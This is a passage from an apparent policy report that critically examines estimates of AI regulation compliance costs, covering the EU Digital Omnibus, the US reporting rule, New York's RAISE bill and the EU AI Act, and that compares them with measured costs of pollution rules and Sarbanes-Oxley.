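The saving is also temporary, although the Commission listed it as recurring every year. Firms save the extra 34% only during the period when the rules would otherwise have applied without standards. If the standards are ready by December 2027, the saving on stand-alone systems ends then. If they are late again, firms will have to comply without them from the fixed dates, and the Omnibus will only have postponed the extra cost.

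The Commission's savings estimate leaves out the ordinary compliance costs that firms can also defer while the rules are suspended. Including them would make the short-term relief larger than estimated, though much of that relief comes from firms not yet doing what the Act requires.

#### The smaller items

The small mid-cap figure appears to contain an error. The Commission says that the EU has 38,000 such companies, that 41% of companies in that size range use AI, that a third of these also develop it, and that the rules concern about 10% of the developers. Those numbers give about 520 companies, not the Commission's 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million. Leaving out the 41% gives roughly 1,250, so the Commission probably forgot that step. It also left out the saving from simpler quality management rules, which it calculated would help about 7,000 small and medium-sized firms, because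 it never estimated the amount.

Registration is an example of a disputed duty that costs little. A company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, had to record this in a public database. The Commission estimated that this took 2.5 hours of work at €40 an hour, and dropping the requirement would have saved €148,500 a year across the EU. Under the Commission's proposal, the company would have kept its reasoning on file and shown it to regulators on request, but regulators can only ask about a system they know exists. The EU's data protection authorities, consumer groups and doctors all objected, and lawmakers restored registration in a simplified form.

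#### What the estimate is worth for the law as passed

Most of the estimated saving on AI literacy depended on a repeal that didn't happen. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) interprets this to mean that they should document their training but need not certify each employee. If the new duty costs as much as the old one, the Commission's total savings estimate falls to about €74–210 million a year. If the main expense was working out what "sufficient" meant, firms may keep much of the literacy saving. Nobody has published a revised figure.

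The Commission's table labels the whole sum "administrative cost savings", but the paperwork savings, from lighter documentation and the end of registration, come to only €2.65 million, less than 1% of the total. The two large items are mainly costs of legal uncertainty, since the survey asked firms what they had spent because the literacy duty was unclear and what they would spend if standards were missing. Better guidance and standards delivered on time would therefore have produced much of the same saving without changing the Act.

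### Late standards and an unclear duty

Industry had a sound case for postponing the high-risk rules, because companies were not at fault for the late standards or the shortage of national authorities. The Commission asked for technical standards in May 2023 but did not revise its request to match the final Act until June 2025, less than three months before the deadline that the standards bodies missed. The shortage of authorities could have left some companies without a local body to certify their products, forcing them to wait or pay for one in another country.

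Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, who have no stake in the outcome and otherwise criticize the package's evidence, call the delay "a rather welcome move" from an empirical point of view. But they warn that tying the start date to standards would make planning difficult, because companies couldn't know when the Commission would declare the tools ready. Lawmakers addressed this problem by setting fixed dates.

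Campaign groups and some standards bodies reasonably worried that a delay would reward companies that had done nothing to prepare. A firm that spent money to be ready by August 2026 now competes for another 16 months with firms that did not. The Delors Centre adds that firms that prepared early may have to pay again to adapt to the changed rules. The Commission expected these adaptation costs to be small and did not estimate them.

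Industry was right that the AI literacy duty was unclear, and the final wording answers that complaint better than the Commission's proposal did. It sets out what companies must do without requiring a result that nobody could measure. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė report the objection that full repeal would have deprived workers of a clear legal basis for demanding training. They also point out that firms need trained staff anyway to meet their other duties under the Act, so repeal might have saved less than it seemed to.

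### A technical change without an impact assessment

EU officials normally assess the effects of a major proposal and compare it with alternatives before they publish it. The Commission skipped this for the Omnibus, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no real options to compare. The Delors Centre considers the amendments substantive.

Parliament and the Council later found alternatives to the Commission's version of the start date, the literacy duty and the registration rule. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to check AI systems for bias. These changes support the critics, because the Commission could have compared options on all four points beforehand.

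The Commission's best defence is that it was short of time. Lawmakers finished only days before the high-risk rules were due to start, and a full assessment could easily have taken the process past the deadline. That justifies a quick proposal to move the dates, but it doesn't explain why the same proposal had to include the literacy and registration changes. The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, and the registration change could have waited for a later bill.

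The legal risk is smaller than the criticism may suggest. The Delors Centre notes that the EU's Court of Justice doesn't always require a formal impact assessment, but it does expect lawmakers to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The Centre's strongest examples of changes open to challenge come from the separate data protection proposal.

### The benefits nobody counted

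The Commission estimated companies' savings without estimating the public's losses. Under its own manual for officials, as the Delors Centre points out, savings estimates should come with an assessment of indirect costs and of benefits. The think tank goes slightly too far in saying that the Commission considered no negative effects. In the staff working document, the Commission acknowledges that a delay could postpone the protection of fundamental rights and judges this proportionate, but it doesn't estimate how much protection would be postponed or for how many people.

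Without that figure, the saving from delay can't show that the delay was worthwhile. Take the low end of the Commission's range, where the rules cost €200 million a year with standards and €268 million without them. If the rules' protection is worth €150 million a year, they cost more than they are worth even with standards, and the EU should change or repeal them. If it is worth €300 million, the rules are worth having at once, and each year of delay loses €32 million more than it saves. Waiting for the standards makes sense only if the protection is worth between €200 million and €268 million. With the 57% increase from the reconstruction, the upper limit would be about €313 million, so waiting would make sense over a wider range. The calculation is crude because it treats each year alike, but it shows why the Commission would have needed to estimate the value of the protection.

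The delay also has a lasting effect that the estimate leaves out. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules cover systems meant for public authorities. Legal 500 explains that this applies to each type and model. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027, and further copies of the same model, could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale. As long as its design doesn't change significantly, its maker saves the whole cost of compliance and the job applicants it screens lose the protection.

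Critics who want lighter regulation are dissatisfied for a different reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only postpone the requirements. The paper is right that most of the requirements will be the same when they start to apply. A company that finds them too expensive even with good standards available will have the same complaint in December 2027, and by then it should be able to say how much they cost.

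## Cost estimates made before the rules applied

Any figure for the cost of a rule is a forecast, or ex ante estimate, until companies have complied with the rule for some time. Besides Brundage's estimate of three employees, there are three notable ex ante estimates for frontier developers. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department published one in the Federal Register (2024) for a proposed reporting rule. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked chatbots how many hours a developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares the cost of complying with proposed EU rules with the cost of building a model.

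Estimates for broader AI rules cover many more companies and are much larger. The Brussels think tank CEPS did a study for the European Commission in 2021 on the likely cost of the AI Act. Mueller used that study in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* to produce a figure that CEPS called grossly exaggerated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). In California, economists estimated the cost of new privacy rules for the state, and Rinehart (2025) recalculated their results in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

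| Rule | Author | Method | What is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule for frontier developers, 2024 proposal | Commerce Department | Not explained | Hours spent on reports | 5,000 hours a year in all, or 333 each for 15 companies |
| New York's RAISE bill, June 2025 | Rinehart | Chatbots' estimates | Hours spent on compliance | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |
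| European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | The Future Society | Salaries, interviews and costs in other industries | Evaluations, documentation and quality management | 0.07–1.34% of total investment per model |
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | CEPS | Study for the Commission | High-risk duties, for a company that meets none of them yet | Up to 17% of investment in a high-risk system |
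| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | European Commission | Impact assessment, supported by the CEPS study | High-risk duties and verification | At most €200–600 million a year |
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | Mueller | 17% of all AI investment, according to CEPS | Compliance by EU businesses | €31 billion over five years |
| California privacy risk assessments | Economists working for the state | Hours × wages × businesses | Staff time | $207 million in the first year, then $31–62 million a year |
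| California rules on automated decisions | Economists working for the state | Hours × wages × businesses | Programmers' time | $835 million in the first year, then $125–250 million a year |
| Both sets of California rules | Rinehart | State's hours and wages, applied to every business under the privacy law | Staff time over ten years | $39–61 billion, apparently ten times too high |

CCIA's $600 billion is not in the table because nearly all of it is tax revenue.

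### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The Commerce Department's proposal covered any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. These companies would notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter. The bureau would then send them questions about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests, and the companies would have 30 days to answer.

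The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, but didn't explain how it reached that number or convert it into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists used for lawyers, the total is about $503,000 a year.

The bureau also estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. The figure of 333 hours per company assumes 15, so it is the minimum if the total is right. If only five companies report, each spends 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) mistakenly calls 333 hours a maximum. The bureau could have given a better estimate by asking developers how long they took to answer the mandatory survey it had sent them on the same subjects in January 2024, but the proposal contains no such figure.

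Three trade groups objected on October 11, 2024 that the estimate was too low. CCIA (2024) wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA, the software industry's association, made the same objection in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), citing its members' experience, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a survey of its own members. None of them gave a figure of its own, although two had heard from the companies that would do the work.

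The official estimate may still have been too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a report would need input from the teams that run the computing clusters, test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. If ten people from these teams each spent two working weeks on every quarterly report, the work would take 3,200 hours a year, almost ten times the official figure, and cost about $322,000 at the lawyers' wage. That would still be a minor expense for a company that trains models at this scale.

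All three groups asked for less frequent reports. This would reduce paperwork, but a developer that reported once a year could train and release a model before the government heard of it. Chaudhry (2024), of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked the bureau on the same day to expand the quarterly reports. SIIA also worried about startups, but the bureau expected the rule to apply only to well-resourced technology companies.

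The only dollar estimate came from outside the affected industry. Rinehart reports that Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At the lawyers' wage, that would pay for 5,700 to 8,100 hours, more than the bureau expected from all the companies together. Rinehart doesn't explain how she calculated the estimate.

Federal agencies have a poor record of estimating paperwork hours. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates. According to Rinehart, it found that agencies had not converted hours into dollars in 76 of them. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Many agencies relied on their analysts' judgment, and their internal reviews missed large errors.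 The GAO's findings are a good reason to distrust the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours, but they don't show that the true number is higher, since agencies erred in both directions.

### What the RAISE estimate comes to in dollars

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. He described the first year's work as a full-time job. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, the first-year estimates equal about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time jobs.

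The highest estimate costs about $283,000 at the lawyers' wage from California:

2,810 hours × $100.61 = $282,714

The bill applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training, so the estimated compliance cost of about $280,000 is at most 0.28% of the cost of a training run. The lowest estimate is about $108,000, or at most 0.11%.

Frontier developers pay many of their staff more than $100.61 an hour. The highest advertised salary The Future Society found for a safety researcher at Anthropic was €424,906, or about €212 an hour. If everyone working on compliance earned that much, 2,810 hours would cost about €600,000, which is still less than 1% of a $100 million training run.

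These amounts cover only staff time and leave out the costs that could matter most, which are computing for additional tests, better protection against theft, revenue lost when a company holds back a model, and liability. In the earlier example of a developer with $500 million in revenue, a month's delay cost $4.2 million, about 15 times the highest estimate for staff time. According to Rinehart, fines started at $5 million, so a 6% chance of the minimum fine would cost a developer slightly more, on average, than all the staff time in the first year.

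So even by an opponent's figures, staff time was a weak objection for the companies the bill covered. Rinehart's stronger objection was that some duties were redundant. He asked why a developer whose model had passed an independent audit should also meet a separate standard of reasonableness before releasing it. He also asked why developers with effective safety protocols should keep records for five years. However, outside checks depend on those records.

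The estimate is also for a bill that never became law. If the chatbots read the text that Rinehart describes, their totals include hours for an audit that New York doesn't require.

### Chatbot estimates are not measurements

These estimates came from chatbots, not from timing employees. A chatbot can produce a plausible number of hours because its training text contains many discussions of compliance, including official estimates and complaints about them. But it has no access to developers' timesheets, and developers had not yet complied with the RAISE bill. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, and the true figure could easily lie outside that range.

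Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They gave the models interviews with those people and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Rinehart told his chatbots to act as compliance officers, but he didn't interview any or compare the chatbots' answers with recorded hours. He could test the method by asking chatbots about an older law for which companies have published their actual hours.

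Rinehart compared the chatbots' estimates with official forecasts. For the Commerce Department's rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, while the official figure was 333. ChatGPT's estimate is lower than the official figure and Grok's is only 14% higher, which doesn't fit Rinehart's conclusion that chatbots "consistently" predicted much higher costs than governments did. These two estimates don't confirm the official figure either, because it had been public for months and could have influenced the chatbots' answers.

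*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) applied the method to AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, and the chatbots also made mistakes there. Grok estimated costs for two systems instead of one and used inconsistent hourly rates. It assigned 40% of the work to data scientists at $80 an hour, 30% to compliance officers at $70, 20% to lawyers at $115 and 10% to administrators at $35. The weighted average is $79.50, but Grok used $65 and $70. The highest of the four chatbots' ten-year cost estimates was 13.4 times the lowest, partly because one was for developing a system and the other for using one.

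Rinehart published the transcripts and marked places where the calculations were wrong, so outsiders can check his work more easily than the Commerce Department's 5,000-hour estimate or the trade groups' surveys. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make three of the four chatbots, are among the companies that frontier safety laws regulate. There is no sign that this affected the chatbots' answers, but it would be a problem if a legislature relied on them.

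### The Future Society's share of investment

In December 2023, EU lawmakers were still negotiating how strictly the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the strictest text then under discussion, the European Parliament's Article 28b.

| Cost per model | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
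| Additional internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model, before compliance | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance as a share of the combined total | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Several assumptions raise the estimated compliance cost. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries and assumed that a developer would need five people for at least three months, in addition to the staff who already tested its models.

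The percentages look small partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips. A developer can use the same chips to train later models, but the calculation assigns their full price to one model. Chips and other hardware make up 97% of the investment in the largest model. If four models shared the hardware equally, compliance would rise from 0.07% to 0.26% of the total for that model and from 1.34% to 1.7% for the smaller one, still below 2% in both cases. The Future Society defends its approach by arguing that capital is the bottleneck and that cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters to rent out. Those points explain why the chips are a barrier to entry, but they don't justify assigning the full price to a single model.

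The cost of making a model safer is a more serious omission. The Future Society assumed that 90% of the largest models would fail their first external evaluation. It included the cost of a second evaluation, but not the cost of fixing the model in between or of the delay. Article 28b would also have required "appropriate levels" of safety, interpretability (how well people can understand the model) and corrigibility (how well they can correct it). Reaching those levels might cost far more than evaluating the model.

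The estimate is therefore useful for the cost of testing and documentation, but it doesn't support its authors' conclusion. They recommended stricter binding rules for models above 10^24 operations "with great confidence" that these would not hinder innovation. That is too confident for calculations that they call back-of-the-envelope and that leave out most of the substantive cost. The final AI Act also differs from Article 28b, and its heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations.

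### The €31 billion claim about the AI Act

CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, calculated for the European Commission that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system. The full 17% applied only to a company that didn't yet meet any of the requirements. In a headline about the study, the legal information service DataGuidance put the cost at 17% of "total AI investment costs", leaving out both the limit to high-risk systems and the assumption about the company.

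Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation then predicted that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years, and that the yearly cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. CEPS inferred that Mueller had multiplied 17% by the highest forecast of total AI investment in the EU.

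If so, his figure for 2025 implies investment of about €64 billion, because 17% of €64 billion is €10.9 billion. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The same calculation then gives:

€64 billion × 10% × 17% = €1.1 billion

The five-year total falls from €31 billion to €3.1 billion. If 5% to 15% of systems are high-risk, as the Commission estimates, the total is between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. Even these totals are too high, because they assume that no company already meets any of the requirements.

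In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller acknowledged that the share of high-risk systems was crucial. His report classed about 35% of the economy's sectors, by value, as high-risk. Applying that share to his total would have reduced it to about €11 billion. CEPS considers even 35% far too high, because the Act regulates particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not every program a school might use.

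In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) added that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would cover a wide range of ordinary software. This was a fair complaint about legal uncertainty, but it doesn't support the €31 billion estimate, because a program that counts as AI is high-risk only if its use is also on the Act's list.

Mueller's argument about small companies was stronger. He claimed that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS traced this to two of its own figures, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system is a set of documented procedures for controlling how a company makes its products. A company pays the setup cost only once, and only if it has no such system. In Mueller's example, a business with €10 million in turnover would lose about 40% of its profits. After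 the first year, maintenance would take about 7%.

Commission staff told a reporter that they had left quality management out of their estimate because most companies making AI systems already had it, and that including it would be "misleading". They were probably right about medical device makers, which have long worked under product safety law. A ten-person startup that sells recruitment software is much less likely to have a quality management system, so the Commission's method understates the cost to such firms. CEPS agrees that the expense matters for small companies.

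CEPS was defending its own study, which the Commission had paid for, so it had a reputation to protect. But anyone can check its main objection against the text of the Act. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticise the Commission's analysis and respond to the Center for Data Innovation, which they call a "high-profile US lobbyist". ITIF (2021) argues that the €31 billion is too low because it excludes lost investment and the departure of entrepreneurs. It calls these costs "unquantifiable", so they can't offset an error in the costs that Mueller did quantify.

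The European Commission doesn't plan to evaluate the Act until 2029. Even then, the compliance costs of high-risk systems will be of little use for estimating those of frontier developers, who have different duties.

### California's privacy rules and a tenfold error

California's economists used much the same formula as the EU's Standard Cost Model. They estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year to assess the privacy risks of its data processing. The hourly cost was $56.40, the simple average of the wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). Each business would therefore spend $6,768.

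The economists didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would need to do this. They calculated the total cost for a quarter, half and all of them, which came to $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. They used the average, $207 million. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour. They expected the cost in later years to be 15% to 30% of the first year's.

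Rinehart fairly objects that averaging three scenarios hides how uncertain the total is, and that many small businesses would hire consultants instead of using their own staff. The 120 hours would cost $17,760 at the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants. His preferred estimate keeps the official wages but assumes that all 52,326 businesses must comply. That assumption is less convincing because the rules apply only to businesses that do certain things, such as selling personal information or using automated systems for significant decisions.

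A much larger problem is that Rinehart's ten-year totals far exceed the sum of the yearly costs. Using the state's own figures, he puts the present value of the costs at $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions. But for risk assessments, $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine add up to only $765 million. For automated decisions, $835 million in the first year and $250 million in each of the next nine add up to $3.1 billion. Discounting future costs to their present value can only make these sums smaller.

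All of his ten-year totals for the California rules appear to be about ten times too high, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. His preferred estimate for risk assessments is $8 billion to $12 billion, which should be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. For automated decisions, it is $31 billion to $49 billion, which should be roughly $3.1 billion to $4.9 billion. His most extreme figure, $210 billion for automated decisions, should be about $21 billion.

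Rinehart's later totals for AB 1018 may have the same problem. The highest first-year cost for a company was $132,000, but the highest ten-year cost was $8.3 million. The company would have to spend about $900,000 in each later year to reach that total, nearly seven times as much as in the first. He warned that his economy-wide figures were rough and "sure to be higher than actual impact", but he attributed this to the way he had counted businesses. The problem does not affect the RAISE estimate, because he reported it in hours per year.

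### What the authors wanted

Everyone who produced these figures had a position to defend. The Commerce Department was proposing the rule whose burden it estimated. The Commission had reason to estimate a low cost for the AI Act when it proposed the Act in 2021, and to find large savings when it proposed the Omnibus in 2025. Mueller opposed the AI Act, and Rinehart published his estimate of hours in an article against the RAISE bill. The Future Society used its memo, released before the last round of negotiations, to ask for stricter rules.

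Critics of the rules didn't always give higher cost estimates than supporters. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, The Future Society's compliance cost of €1.4 million is about five times Rinehart's highest estimate of $283,000. The two aren't strictly comparable, because The Future Society's figure is per model and includes outside evaluators' fees, while Rinehart's is per year and covers only staff time. But The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called its larger figure negligible, while Rinehart called the RAISE bill a "bureaucratic burden".

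Rinehart and The Future Society disagree mainly about how much the spending improves safety, and more accurate hour counts would not settle that. Rinehart argues that the danger of biological and chemical weapons lies in access to the materials, and that filters and monitoring around a model matter more than the model itself. If he is right, even $283,000 a year could be wasted. The Future Society regards evaluation as crucial to making models safe and reliable, which would justify spending far more than €1.4 million.

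## Costs measured after rules took effect

By early December 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have published what it spends on complying with an AI safety law, and no regulator or academic survey appeared to have measured this spending. Evidence on costs measured after companies have complied therefore has to come from older laws on pollution, workplace safety, company accounts and personal data.

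### What exists for AI rules

Most of the duties are too new to have a measured cost, and some haven't started yet. Costs in the first year of SB 53 may not be typical either. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports among the choices for California to make early on. Both choices affect how much work developers have to do.

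Expert opinion is the nearest thing to evidence on SB 53's costs. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". That suggests the law adds little cost, but she was speaking before it applied. The same article describes companies struggling to disclose their safety policies without giving away trade secrets, a problem that existing safety work doesn't solve.

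Surveys on the EU AI Act have mostly asked about expectations. In its *AI Survey 2025* (2025), the Irish law firm Arthur Cox asked organisations which areas of the Act would cost them most. Data management and AI governance each drew 19% of answers, risk management 16%, and compliance and reporting 13%. The firm also found that 28% of respondents were developing AI tools in-house but only 14% expected the Act to affect them heavily, and it concluded that many may have underestimated the impact. But the firm sells advice on the Act, and respondents may instead have expected little impact because most in-house tools are not high-risk and so carry few duties.

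Academic papers still rely on the old forecasts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, or cost as much as €400,000. Neither passage mentions that the 17% figure assumed a company that met none of the requirements. Readers who see that figure in several recent papers may mistake a 2021 forecast for a settled finding.

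The easiest costs to measure would be for documents that developers write only because the law requires them, such as the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California. A developer could record the hours its staff spend on these and publish the total without revealing anything about its models.

### How forecasts for other US rules turned out

Rinehart calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". For environmental and workplace safety rules, some evidence suggests that the estimates are more often too high than too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared government forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of what the rules cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

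Harrington and colleagues' 1999 working paper, an earlier version of the study, covers 25 rules and gives a fuller breakdown. It counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's margin of error or within 25% of a single estimate.

| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
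| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The first row explains much of the third, because total cost depends on how much pollution companies remove as well as on the cost of removing each unit. Several rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Spending under a 1976 rule on coke ovens was far below the forecast mainly because companies did not fully comply. If developers spend less on SB 53 than anyone predicted, somebody will have to check whether they did what the law requires before concluding that it was cheap to follow.

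In other cases, companies found cheaper methods. Forecasters expected the scrubbers that clean power station smoke to remove 80–85% of the sulfur dioxide, but they typically removed about 95%. When the US planned to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial way to make the compound that later replaced one of them in most new car air conditioners.

Harrington and colleagues also blame the way agencies make forecasts. Officials often soften a rule at the last moment without updating its estimated cost. Some estimate the maximum because a low figure could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court. Companies complain when an estimate is too low, but hardly anyone has a reason to correct one that is too high.

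AI testing could become cheaper, as scrubbing did, for instance if developers automate more of it. But a pollution limit usually stays fixed while engineers look for cheaper ways to meet it, whereas the EU Code expects state-of-the-art safety work. Developers may therefore have to spend the savings from cheaper tests on running more of them.

Cost forecasts for AI rules aren't necessarily too high. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, and agencies overestimated the costs of at least seven of those eight. Frontier AI laws contain no such incentives. For rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the forecast cost per unit was too high for three, too low for four and accurate for four. The workplace safety agency's record was similarly balanced. These two records are probably the better guide to frontier AI laws, and they don't favour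 either side.

The comparison also covers only direct costs, leaving out managers' attention, discouraged investment and slower innovation, the burdens that AI companies and investors complain about most. The EPA partly funded the work, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there, so the researchers had some reason to favor the agency. Their finding that it often overestimated total costs was not especially flattering, though it was some evidence against the charge that regulators hide the burden of their rules.

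The clearest underestimates of cost were for a ban on the pesticide aldicarb, whose substitutes worked less well than expected, and a rule on powered work platforms. Harrington and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Fraas and Lutter found that the EPA had left waste such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its estimates for three hazardous-waste rules because it wasn't sure the rules applied to it, though officials later decided that they did. When another rule exempted this waste, the estimated saving was $200 million. Forecasts for AI laws could be too low for the same reason if a regulator or court decides that a law covers more models than its drafters expected.

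Forecasts of benefits have a poor record too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that a later series of reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found that benefits had been overestimated by at least 25% for 10 of 22 rules or requirements and underestimated for six. Supporters of an AI safety law therefore face uncertainty about its benefits as well as its costs.

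### Industry's own forecasts

There is less evidence on industry's forecasts. In 1980, the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared whole sectors' spending on pollution equipment with earlier predictions. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Harrington and colleagues, who summarise the study, warn that sector-wide totals are hard to interpret because they don't show what any particular rule cost.

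The best-known case is the 1990 law that made US power stations cut sulfur dioxide and let them trade permits to emit it. Early industry estimates reached $1,500 per ton, but by the late 1990s a permit cost about $150. A permit's price reflects the cost of removing one more ton, not the average cost of all the cuts, so the gap doesn't show that industry exaggerated tenfold. Railway deregulation had also made it easier to ship low-sulfur coal east, which reduced emissions independently of the law. The government's forecast of the total cost of the programme's first phase was about right, because companies spent heavily on scrubbers.

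Companies can overestimate compliance costs in good faith. A company that doesn't yet know the final rule may quote the price of equipment already on sale instead of paying engineers to look for something cheaper. An AI developer asked about a draft law might estimate the cost of a separate team and new documents, then find that its existing staff and system cards cover most of the work.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the price of an audit

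Pollution rules mostly make companies change equipment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, relies on documents and audits, so it is closer to the frontier AI laws. Section 404 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and many must also hire an outside auditor to check that assessment. Forecasts of the compliance costs were much too low.

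The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that section 404 would cost about $91,000 per company, excluding the auditor's extra fees. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the agency almost lost its credibility over this figure. Accounting Today reports that Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, later surveyed 217 companies and found an average cost of $4.36 million. Internal costs alone averaged $1.34 million, about 15 times the SEC's figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the surveyed companies, with average revenue of $5 billion, were much larger than most of those covered by the SEC's estimate.

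Companies also underestimated their own costs, even though they had reason to exaggerate them. In January 2004 FEI's members expected to pay $1.93 million on average. Accounting Today's *SOX Compliance Cost Estimates Soar 62% Since January* gives a revised forecast of $3.14 million, and the eventual cost was $4.36 million, 39% above that forecast. The estimates were probably too low because neither the companies nor their auditors had done this work before.

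Complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) later took less time. FEI's *Average 2007 SOX Compliance Cost $1.7 Million* reports that companies' internal hours fell by 8.6% in a year and outside consultants' hours by 13.7%. The average cost also fell, but that doesn't by itself prove that companies saved money, because the later survey covered a different group.

This is a reason to expect the Illinois audit to cost more than its supporters suggest, at least in the first years, especially since frontier safety auditors have even less experience and fewer standards than financial auditors had in 2004. Still, the audit would have to be very expensive to threaten the companies required to have one. A developer with $500 million in revenue that paid $4.36 million a year, more than 15 times Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's law, would spend about 0.9% of its revenue. The Illinois audit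 is also narrower than a financial audit, since it mainly concerns a single safety framework rather than controls across a whole business.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Compliance costs measured under Sarbanes-Oxley are also evidence that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that larger companies paid more to comply, but that compliance was a heavier burden for smaller ones. It also found that later exemptions probably gave small companies some financial relief.

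An earlier GAO report found, according to Fox News, that companies with a stock market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. Section 404 can't explain the whole gap, because the SEC had given small companies until July 2007 to comply with it. Part of the gap exists because any audit takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

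The experience with Sarbanes-Oxley supports what startups' representatives say about fixed costs, but it also supports the revenue threshold that state legislators have already adopted. It is a stronger argument against removing that threshold, or extending audits to startups, than against the current laws.

GAO also reports that, more than two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley passed, the law's costs are still hard to separate from companies' other costs. There may never be a precise figure for SB 53's costs unless lawmakers decide in advance what companies should record.

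### What the GDPR did to technology companies

The closest digital precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Economists have studied it by comparing companies and products before and after that date, often with American ones as a comparison group. The results are the industry's best evidence that digital regulation can do damage well beyond the cost of paperwork.

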